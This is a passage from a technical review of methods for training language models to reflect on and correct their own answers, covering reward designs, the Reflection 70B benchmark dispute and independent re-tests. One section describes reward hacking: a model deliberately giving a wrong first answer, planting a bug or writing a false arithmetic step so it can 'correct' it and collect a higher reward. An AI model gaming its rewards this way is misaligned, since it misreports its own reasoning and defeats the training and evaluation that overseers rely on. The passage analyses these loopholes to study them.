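They tried this on two tasks with models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In function calling, the model has to pick the right software tool for a request and fill in its parameters exactly. In Countdown, it has to combine a few numbers into an equation with a given result, such as making 24 from 2, 6 and 12 (12 + 6 × 2). They trained each model only on problems it had failed at least once. The table averages the published scores over the models trained on each task.

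| Average accuracy, % | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling, first attempt (4 models) | 52.9 | 60.6 |
| Function calling, after reflection and retry | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Countdown, first attempt (6 models) | 14.6 | 26.9 |
| Countdown, after reflection and retry | 19.4 | 35.5 |

When allowed a retry, trained models score 9.0 points higher than untrained ones on function calling and 16.0 points higher on Countdown. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained the most, rising from 10.2% to 45.0% on Countdown. With two attempts each at function calling, a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 slightly outperformed an untrained one ten times its size, 77.3% to 76.6%.

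But most of the improvement already appears on the first attempt, before the model has written any reflection. The gain from retrying grew by about one point in function calling and nearly four in Countdown. The researchers suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general, but their check for side effects gives this little support. They ran all ten trained models on four unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Most scores moved by less than a point. Three fell by more, all in mathematics and all in models trained on Countdown. The largest drop was from 84.2% to 82.1% on GSM8K. These results suggest that training on reflection does little damage to other abilities, but better general reasoning should have raised some of the scores.

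It seems more likely that the models learned about the task. An explanation of a failed Countdown attempt can include a new search for the equation, and rewarding that explanation would then also train the model to solve Countdown problems. In function calling, the smallest model chose the wrong tool on 33.9% of first attempts before training and 21.3% after, while its rate of wrong parameters stayed at 25.3%. This suggests that it learned which tool to choose. The team did not test whether a model trained on one task reflects better on the other.

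The method also needs a model that can already do the task some of the time. Models with 1 billion parameters or fewer could not answer or reflect well enough for their results to be worth reporting, and Llama-3.2-3B could not learn to correct itself in function calling.

### Judging the quality of a reflection

Wang and colleagues reward reflections for being good, whatever happens afterwards. Their method, RLERR (Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards), starts from a model that has already been through SCFT, their fine-tuning on the model's own critiques. A strong language model such as GPT-4o reads the whole trace, finds the places where the model checks itself, works out whether the steps in question were right, and gives a score from 0 to 10:

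- 0 to 2 if the reflection calls a correct step wrong or a wrong step correct
- 3 to 5 if it is vague, repeats the same faulty logic, or finds an error without fixing it
- 6 to 8 if it finds and fixes an error
- 9 or 10 if it checks the answer by a different method, breaks out of a loop or finds a shortcut

The experiments combine this score with a reward for the correct answer. Training uses about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

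For the 7-billion-weight model, RLERR raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 and from 45.4% to 48.1% on AIME 2025, compared with SCFT alone. The biggest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 48.7% to 57.0%. Accuracy did not improve on the easier MATH-500. The 1.5-billion-weight model gained about three percentage points on each AIME.

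Comparing RLERR with SCFT alone is a weak test of the reflection reward, because RLERR also adds reinforcement learning on thousands of new problems. Wang and colleagues ran a better test, comparing both rewards together with each one alone, but only on the smaller model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at around 42% to 44% during training with either reward alone, and peaked near 49% with both. However, the same model scores 44.2% in their main results, about the same as the single-reward runs. The five-point gap is also only one or two AIME problems, so this is weak evidence that combining the rewards helps.

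The evidence is better that the trained model became a more useful critic. The 7-billion-parameter model reviewed another Qwen model's answers to AIME 2024 and raised the score from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 33.3% for the version trained with SCFT alone. It corrected nine wrong answers and changed one correct answer to a wrong one. But it can solve 63.1% of these problems without seeing a draft, so it may have solved many of them from scratch instead of critiquing the answers.

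### Writing, reviewing and rewriting code

In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a program, review it and write a corrected version, all in one output. During training, an automatic system runs every version against tests. In use, the model gets no test results and has to find bugs by reading its code. The model was trained from Qwen3-8B on about 16,800 programming problems, without supervised fine-tuning.

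An output that departs from the required format earns nothing. Otherwise, with up to five reflections, the reward is

1 + 0.5 × T + E

T awards 1 if the last version passes every test, and adds half of a weighted average of the revisions' scores. A revision scores close to +1 for a large improvement, close to −1 for a large decline, −1 for leaving faulty code no better, and +0.05 for leaving perfect code perfect. E favours using fewer reflections. With n reflections, it awards 1/n if the last version passes every test, and adds the total improvement divided by n − 1 (or by 1 if n = 1).

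For an output with one reflection, where each version passes either all the tests or none, the formula gives these rewards:

| First version to second version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails to passes | 3.75 |
| Passes to passes | 2.51 |
| Fails to fails | 0.75 |
| Passes to fails | −0.25 |

The formula and settings published by Jiang and colleagues give a higher reward for fixing a broken program than for writing a correct first version and then making one brief improvement. This contradicts their statement that the second earns the highest reward.

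| Problems solved, % | Qwen3-8B | ReflexiCoder, one answer | ReflexiCoder, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| Codeforces | 23.7 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

The training helped, especially on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, but very little of the improvement comes from reviewing code. The middle column shows the model without the prompt that asks for reflection, and restoring the prompt adds only 0.4 to 1.9 points. With the prompt, the model wrote exactly one reflection on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 in BigCodeBench. Jiang and colleagues regard this as disciplined, but reviewing code exactly once, however hard the problem, seems more like following a routine. Even with reflection, the model averaged 2,215 tokens per HumanEval problem, compared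 with 4,170 for Qwen3-8B.

Even so, rewarding revisions may be a good way to train a model that writes only one version. Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a plain reward for passing the tests, and it scored 5.2 points lower on average than ReflexiCoder on three harder benchmarks. Removing only the scores for revisions lowered the result on LiveCodeBench from 52.2% to 39.2%, but lowered it on HumanEval by just 1.2 points. It is unclear why the effect differs so much.

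### Learning from an expert's failures

In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary reward for a correct final answer but change what the model reads. They collected 69,000 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had failed to solve a mathematics problem, and call them Golden Negative Trajectories. Developers normally discard such traces. Early in training, many of the model's attempts start from the problem, a failed trace, and an instruction to find the errors, fix them and solve the problem. The share of these attempts gradually falls to zero, so by the end the model works from the problem alone, as it does in use.

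The main baseline is GRPO without the failed traces. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.0% over six mathematics benchmarks after training with plain GRPO, and 42.4% with the traces. More than half of that difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva, where accuracy rose from 19.1% to 37.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and did not improve on MATH-500. The method also raised the six-benchmark average for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by 5.1 points.

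The average score on three benchmarks outside mathematics nearly doubled, from 20.9% to 40.0%. Bi and colleagues take the gain on one of them, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, as a sign of general reasoning ability. But the GRPO model scored 22.5% there, less than the 25% or so expected from random guessing, since most of the questions have four options. It was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form, and a model that did so could gain 40 points without reasoning any better.

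Bi and colleagues tested what makes the traces useful by measuring how much a trace raised the model's accuracy over solving the problem directly. Failed traces from DeepSeek-R1 helped most, and the model's own failed traces helped only a little. Accuracy fell when the model was given a weaker model's failed trace, a failed DeepSeek-R1 trace from a different problem, a trace with its steps shuffled, or only the wrong final answer. The correct opening of the trace and the part with the error both helped.

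So extra text and the instruction to reflect do not fully explain the model's improvement. Part of what the smaller model gained was a hint about how to start, since a failed solution by a much stronger model contains a lot of good mathematics. Some of the solutions marked as failures may contain the right answer, because automatic checkers sometimes reject a correct answer in an unusual form. The finished model doesn't appear to reflect at greater length. Its responses averaged about 420 tokens late in training, while those of the GRPO model passed 800.

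### How to earn the rewards without checking anything

A reward for the final answer, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ReflectRL, is the hardest to cheat if the goal is correct answers, but it is the least specific to reflection. A model can solve the problem on its first pass, add "let me double-check", restate its steps and receive the full reward. In ReflectRL, it can also earn the reward by following the sound first steps of the expert's trace and ignoring the instruction to find the error.

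Rewards for improvement require a better second answer, but the model can produce one by solving the problem again from scratch without working out what was wrong. It could also get the first answer wrong on purpose. If SCoRe added up the rewards for both attempts and applied the total to both, a wrong answer followed by a right one would receive 11, and two right answers only 2. SCoRe avoids this by not applying the improvement bonus to the tokens of the first attempt, so those tokens receive a higher reward when the first answer is right. ReflexiCoder doesn't separate the rewards this way, because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output. A model could therefore increase its reward from 2.51 to 3.75 by planting a bug and then removing it. There is no sign in ReflexiCoder's high single-answer scores that it learned to do this, although those scores come from a different prompt than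 the one used in training.

Rewarding the reflection itself seems the most direct approach, but it requires a definition of a good reflection. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* treats a reflection as good if the retry that follows it succeeds. Such a reflection could be a diagnosis, a general tip such as "use every number exactly once", or the answer itself. Some retries also succeed by luck, though comparing many reflections on the same failure should average out much of that.

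RLERR relies on a language model's judgement, a kind of reward that DeepSeek avoided for reasoning. Its scale also gives 6 to 8 to a trace with a mistake that is later corrected, but has no description that fits a trace that is right throughout and includes a simple, accurate check. A model could raise its score by deliberately writing 17 × 4 = 58 instead of 68 and then correcting itself. The accuracy reward would not discourage this, because the final answer would still be right.

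## Independent tests of reported gains

The people who develop a training method usually test it themselves, choosing the benchmark, the prompts and the model to compare with. A careless choice of any of these can make the method look better than it is. Outsiders have re-tested several models that write reflections. They confirmed some of the reported gains, measured smaller gains in other cases, and found almost no gain in the best-known case.

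### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on X as "the world's top open-source model". VentureBeat (2024) reported that Shumer had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to find and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. The training examples came from Glaive, Sahil Chaudhary's synthetic-data company. Shumer later said he had invested a small amount in Glaive. The announced scores included 99.2% on GSM8K, which would mean about 11 wrong answers.

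The model wrote its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. When it found a mistake, it could add a tagged reflection within the reasoning. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) shows an example in which the model counts two r's in "strawberry", reflects, and changes the answer to three. Shumer trained the model on examples like this.

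The blogger Iaso, in *Reflection is cooked*, ran a compressed copy of the public weights and asked the same question. The model spelled the word S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-Y, with one r missing, and counted two. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, repeated the misspelling and answered three. Asked for 2 + 2, it wrote 3 and then corrected this to 4. A model of this size rarely gets 2 + 2 wrong, so it may have learned to make the error as well as to correct it, which can happen when the SFT loss covers the whole trace. Two outputs from a compressed copy are weak evidence for this explanation.

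On 7 September, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis posted its own result for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. According to a second article by VentureBeat (2024), the public weights scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that the upload to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had gone wrong, and he gave some testers access to a version on a private server. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version, though still below the announced level, and could not verify which model it was testing. Enigrand's forum post *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"* includes a later statement from the company, which added that newer public weights again did much worse than the private version.

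Many users suspected that the server was not running Reflection 70B. They reported that its answers left out the word "Claude" and that it split text into tokens as Anthropic's Claude models do. Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, reported that the model behind the server then seemed to change several times, to versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and finally to a Llama model. One X user accused Shumer of fraud. A defender, replying to gileneo in the forum thread *Report*, blamed a fault at the service that passed on users' requests and said that nobody could reproduce the suspicious outputs.

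Chaudhary denied using any other company's model or filtering out any words. He said he could reproduce some of the odd behaviour and had run the server on Glaive's machines, where Shumer had no access to the code. If the training examples included text by Claude, the model might well call itself Claude, but this would not change how it splits text into tokens. Outsiders saw only the server's answers, so they could not prove which model wrote them.

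Shumer apologised on 10 September for having got ahead of himself. Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem, along with the weights, the training data and the code for training and testing. VentureBeat (2024) reported both sets of scores:

| Reflection 70B | Announced, % | Glaive's re-run, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.9 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
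| HumanEval | 91.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.2 | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1 | 87.6 | −2.5 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code for the inflated scores on MATH and GSM8K. He said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic had hosted the model, pointed out that at least four had changed. The fall on HumanEval was only three programs out of 164, but the nine-point fall on MATH is harder to attribute to chance.

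Neither column shows whether the reflection training helped, because that requires testing Llama 3.1 70B on the same questions with similar prompts. A tester called Kristoph came close to doing this. His notes, which appear in a second thread by gileneo (2024), also titled *Report*, cover eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reflection 70B scored within 1 or 2 points of Llama 3.1 70B in seven subjects and 3 points higher in mathematics. When Llama had five worked examples in its prompt, it usually scored slightly higher than Reflection 70B. According to Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, a machine-written summary of a video by Shumer, Shumer retrained the model with Glaive's data and scripts and also got scores far below those announced.

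Shumer's training on these examples seems to have added little. This is weaker evidence about reflection training in general, because Shumer had the model copy written corrections. Kumar and colleagues also found that copying corrections did little to improve self-correction, and had more success with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning.

### Re-tests under common conditions

Even when developers release the right weights and their code has no bugs, a score on a small benchmark depends a lot on chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how much the same model's scores vary in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They ran reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems from another American competition.

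They varied the seed, temperature and top-p. The seed fixes the random choices a model makes when it picks tokens. The temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points for a 1.5B model, 6 for a 7B model |
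| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |

Instruction-tuned models did worse when prompted without their usual chat format. A low limit on output length also reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long answers. This can make a model that reflects at length look worse than it is, because the test may cut it off before it answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested more than 30 models on the same hardware and software, choosing the best sampling settings for each. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC problems and three on the other benchmarks. A selection of the results:

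| Accuracy, % | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| + reinforcement learning (Open-RS1) | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| + reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| + reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
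| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| + reinforcement learning (Open Reasoner Zero) | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| + SFT on reasoning traces (OpenThinker) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

Reinforcement learning added little to models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain on any of them. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks.

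Base models gained much more, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions often did about as well. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception. Some of the gains on AIME 2024 also did not carry over to AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models or their settings had become too specialised for the older test. That is plausible, but it is hard to measure a gain on AIME 2025 when a model solves fewer than three of the 30 problems.

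Gains from SFT on reasoning traces held up best. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.3% on AIME 2024, close to the 55.5% that DeepSeek had reported. This does not show that SFT is better in general, because OpenThinker learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, while the models in the table that used reinforcement learning on a base model did not learn from a larger model.

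The re-tests also help check some of the gains developers have reported for reflection training. In the re-tests, the distilled 7-billion-weight model scored 39.0% on AIME 2025. This matches Wang and colleagues' starting score, but Chen and colleagues' starting score was much lower, and their model reached only 37.5% even after they trained it to recover from mistakes. Chen and colleagues probably used different test settings, so their training may have helped the model cope with those settings more than it improved its reasoning.

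ReflectRL's 18-point lead over ordinary GRPO on the Minerva benchmark looks doubtful for a similar reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other teams' versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and measured scores between 30.1% and 34.9%. ReflectRL's 37.5% would be only 3 to 7 points higher.

### What repeated runs can fix

Suppose a model solves half of the 30 problems in one year's AIME, where each is worth 3.3 points. If the 30 problems are a random draw from all problems of this kind, the standard error of the score, which is the typical distance from the model's true accuracy, is

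√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. A 95% interval would run from roughly 32% to 68%.

Developers often run the test many times and report the average. To see what this achieves, let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving problem i. With n problems and k runs, the square of the standard error is

(V + S / k) / n

where V is the variance of pᵢ across problems and S is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). V measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for the model, and S measures the model's luck on each problem. More runs shrink only the second term.

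For example, the model might solve half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then V is 0.16 and S is 0.09. The standard error is 9.1 points with one run and 7.4 with 16, and more runs cannot bring it below 7.3. Chance alone makes single runs on the same 30 problems vary by about 5.5 points, which is close to what Hochlehnert and colleagues saw on AIME for many models. Averaging 16 runs cuts this to 1.4 points.

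Repeated runs can therefore measure quite precisely how well a model does on AIME 2024, but they give much weaker evidence of how well it would do on new problems.

When two models answer the same problems, some of the remaining error cancels out, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. How much cancels depends on how evenly the gain is spread across the problems. If training raises the chance of success from 10% to 90% on three of 30 problems and changes nothing on the rest, the average gain is 8 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points however many times each problem is run. A different set of 30 problems might well have shown no gain.

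### Random rewards as a control

A precisely measured gain can still have little to do with what the developers meant to teach. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding a particular wrong answer worked about as well as random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse, and that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

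A low starting score may explain part of the reported gain. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues' paper, and found that most reported baselines well below the official or standardised scores. In some cases, the trained model did worse than the original model does with a proper prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 without any training, more than random rewards achieved. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards still did better than the prompt.

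In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues argue that training with random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of the clip function in GRPO, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, but the lower limit can stop its fall at 72%. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits, at 1.2% and 0.8%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so on balance the likely tokens gain probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, already had a habit of writing program code as part of its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

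Another possibility is contamination, meaning that the test questions were already in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares correct rewards with random, inverted and deliberately wrong ones. On new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

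However, contamination cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. In one experiment, they replaced the questions in the training prompts with meaningless tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, an OLMo-2 model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model seems to have learned to use skills it already had, since the training contained neither problems nor information about correct answers.

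Looking only at the best runs exaggerates how well this works. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model 16 times on a fixed set of answers with random rewards. The best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points.

For reflection training, the corresponding control is to repeat the training with the same number of rewards, assigned to random reflections. The original run's gain over this control would show how much the model learned from having its good reflections rewarded. Including a model from another family would also help, since Qwen models respond unusually well to almost any reward. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model benefited from uninformative rewards on only two kinds of logic puzzle.

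### Answer format and contaminated tests

A model can also gain points by writing the same answer in a different place. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge in which the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the model after reinforcement learning puts the letter B in an answer box. Both answers are right, but a scoring program that checks only the box marks the base model wrong.

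Lyu scored the outputs of four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained from it, on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. With scoring programs from public code, the trained models gained 22.5 points on average. With a program that accepts the answer in either of two places, they gained only 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. When other language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%.

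All of these models had about 7 billion parameters. Another team trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a different recipe, and almost none of its gain came from format, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. Format also made almost no difference on MATH-500 and GSM8K when the scoring program read only boxed answers, since the models boxed nearly all their readable answers before and after training.

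Lyu's result makes it more likely that format explains the 40-point gain on ARC-Challenge that Bi and colleagues reported for ReflectRL. Anyone with the stored outputs could check this by rescoring them, without repeating the training, so developers have a good reason to publish outputs as well as weights.

Contamination is harder to check. Developers can search their fine-tuning data for test questions, as Shumer said he had done for Reflection 70B, but they usually cannot search the base model's pretraining data. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, warned at the time that a model can also train on paraphrased test questions, which are harder to find. New questions are a better check. Scale AI wrote a fresh set in the style of GSM8K and found that some model families, including Phi and Mistral, did noticeably worse on it than on GSM8K, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little sign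 of this drop.

Large developers' headline scores have held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, re-ran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each developer. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. The check covers only one benchmark, and it tested finished models, so it does not show which part of their training produced the scores.

### The same token budget

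A model that reflects writes more, and a base model could use the same extra tokens to answer several times and take a majority vote. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over nine independent attempts is right 73% of the time. If reflection training made answers nine times as long and raised accuracy to 70%, voting would be the better use of the tokens. But voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong, for example from 40% for a single attempt to 27% for the vote.

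Hu and colleagues' distilled model wrote about twelve times as many tokens per problem as its base model. A fair test would compare one answer from the distilled model with a vote over twelve answers from the base model. The distilled model would probably still win on AIME 2024, because the base model solved only 16.8% of those problems and voting rarely helps when a model is seldom right.

In a related comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over the model it started from shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. Reinforcement learning had mostly made it more reliable on problems that the original model could already sometimes solve. For s1.1, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the lead over its starting model grew from 5.7 points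 to 13.5. Users can't pick out a right attempt without a way to check answers, so these ten-attempt scores show what a model could reach rather than the accuracy a user would get.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test any method that rewards reflection directly. The reported gains for SCoRe and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* come from the developers' own experiments. Outsiders cannot re-test SCoRe's main models, which are versions of Gemini whose weights Google has not released, but they could try the method on an open model. To confirm the result, researchers would need to measure more than accuracy. They would also have to count how many wrong answers the second attempt corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong, and compare the pair of attempts with two independent answers from a model that had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

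## Training experiments that vary the amount of reflection

Re-testing a model can confirm that it improved, but not which part of the training data improved it. To find out, researchers train copies of one model on sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as the amount of reflection. Any reliable difference between the copies must then come from the data. Varying only the amount of reflection is difficult because examples with more reflection are also longer. These experiments measure what a model learns from reflections in its training data, which may differ from what it gains by writing reflections when it answers; Kang and colleagues studied both.

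### How often reflections change the answer

Kang and colleagues began by counting reflections in eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, four trained with reinforcement learning and four with distillation. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks. More than half came from the two AIME sets, because the models attempted each AIME problem 32 times.

Another language model read the traces line by line and marked the candidate answers. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they reviewed, but they did not look for candidates the model had missed. The text between two consecutive candidate answers counted as one reflection.

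Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models generated between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, and those tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures slightly understate the benefit of reflection, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that ended up right. The table averages the published scores over the eight models, and its last column gives the net gain as a share of the wrong first answers.

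| | First candidate right, % | Final answer right, % | Wrong first answers recovered, net % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 5 |
| AMC | 88.5 | 89.0 | 5 |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2 | 75.1 | 19 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 42 |

Reflection corrected about four in ten wrong answers on MATH-500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, but almost none on AIME 2024. The models also reflected more on the easier problems, averaging 5.6 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2024. Some of the corrections may only be changes of notation. AIME answers are whole numbers, while many answers in MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are expressions, and an automatic checker may reject a half-simplified expression that the model later finishes simplifying.

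Kang and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-8B's reflections by training a small model to detect candidate answers and stopping at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 3.5 points that the reflections had added by their count. When they used a second small model to pick out questions that deserved more reflection, and let Qwen3-8B continue to a third candidate on those, accuracy was 81.8% and the token saving was 24.5%.

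### Cutting the training traces short

If reflections rarely change the answer, it is odd that models learn so much from traces full of them. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces with different amounts of reflection. They prepared the data in four steps:

1. They took DeepSeek-R1's traces for a large collection of mathematics problems, and had Qwen3-8B write a second set.
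2. They kept a trace only if it ended in the right answer and gave that answer as a candidate more than six times.
3. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and let the model that wrote the trace finish with a final answer. They did the same at the second candidate, the third and so on up to the sixth, which gave six versions of the data.
4. They removed examples until every version had 28 million tokens. This left 6,754 problems in the version cut at the first candidate and 3,405 in the version cut at the sixth.

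The version cut at the first candidate answer has no reflection after that answer, but it can still contain doubts and backtracking before it. The experiment therefore varies only the reflection that follows an answer.

Models trained on the traces cut at the sixth candidate did better. The table shows how much of their lead came from better first answers and how much from later correction, averaged over the two models and five benchmarks.

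| Traces written by | Total lead, points | From better first answers | From later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

In both cases, most of the lead comes from the first answer. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, however, later correction accounts for 30% of the lead, so the result is less clear-cut than it seems from the Qwen3-8B figures.

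Kang and colleagues think that traces with more reflection help the model with new problems by exposing it to several ways of solving the same problem. They did not test this directly, but their data rule out two simpler explanations, that the models thought longer before their first answer and that they had more first solutions to learn from. The length up to the first answer stayed about the same, and the additional tokens, 5,636 per trace on average, came after it. The models trained on more reflection had about half as many first solutions to learn from.

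Filtering the problems may limit how widely the result applies, though it can't explain the lead by itself, because every version went through the same filter. Models repeat their answers most on easy problems, so a filter that requires more than six repetitions probably favours easy problems, and a model may not learn much from an extra easy problem. With harder problems, doubling the number of problems might help more than five rounds of checking.

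Repetition is a more serious rival explanation. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained copies of Olmo3-7B, an open base model, with the same number of weight updates but different numbers of examples. The model trained for one pass over 51,200 traces averaged 17% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, while the model trained for 32 passes over 1,600 traces averaged 39%. Much of the difference came from learning to finish responses within the length limit, which the model did 24% of the time after one pass and 89% of the time after 32.

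Halving the number of problems may therefore do little harm, and going over the same solution again may itself help. A trace that confirms its answer five times is a kind of repetition in different words, so the models in the cutting experiment may have benefited from repetition rather than from seeing different methods. Kang and colleagues' data can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could test them by training one model on six independent solutions to each problem and another on six paraphrases of one solution, with the same number of tokens.

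### More examples of successful correction

Kang and colleagues also tested whether a model corrects itself more often after training on more corrections. They found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had generated one trace with at least one successful correction and another that only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets from these problems, with the share of corrective traces ranging from 0% to 100%.

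The share of corrective traces in the training data made no clear difference. Llama's accuracy varied between 25.6% and 27.3% and Qwen's between 43.1% and 44.8%, with no trend in either. The chance that a correct candidate followed a wrong one was 4.1% for the Qwen model trained on no corrective traces and 3.6% for the one trained only on corrective traces. For Llama, the figures were 5.0% and 5.3%. These results agree with Kumar and colleagues' finding that copying corrections is a poor way to learn self-correction. The experiment is not a very strong test, because a trace counted as corrective if it had at least one correction, and most of its other reflections may have been confirmations.

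Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of its reflections rose by 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### Setting the number of backtracks

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, used programs to write the training traces, which let them control the amount of reflection more tightly than they could with traces from a reasoning model. For Sudoku and the number puzzle Countdown, a search program found the solution and the dead ends around it. The team then added a chosen number of dead ends to each trace, each followed by a return to the last sound step. For Arc 1D, in which the model must work out the rule that transforms a row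 of coloured cells, the program tried a wrong rule before the right one. The team fine-tuned models on these traces, then trained them with reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle.

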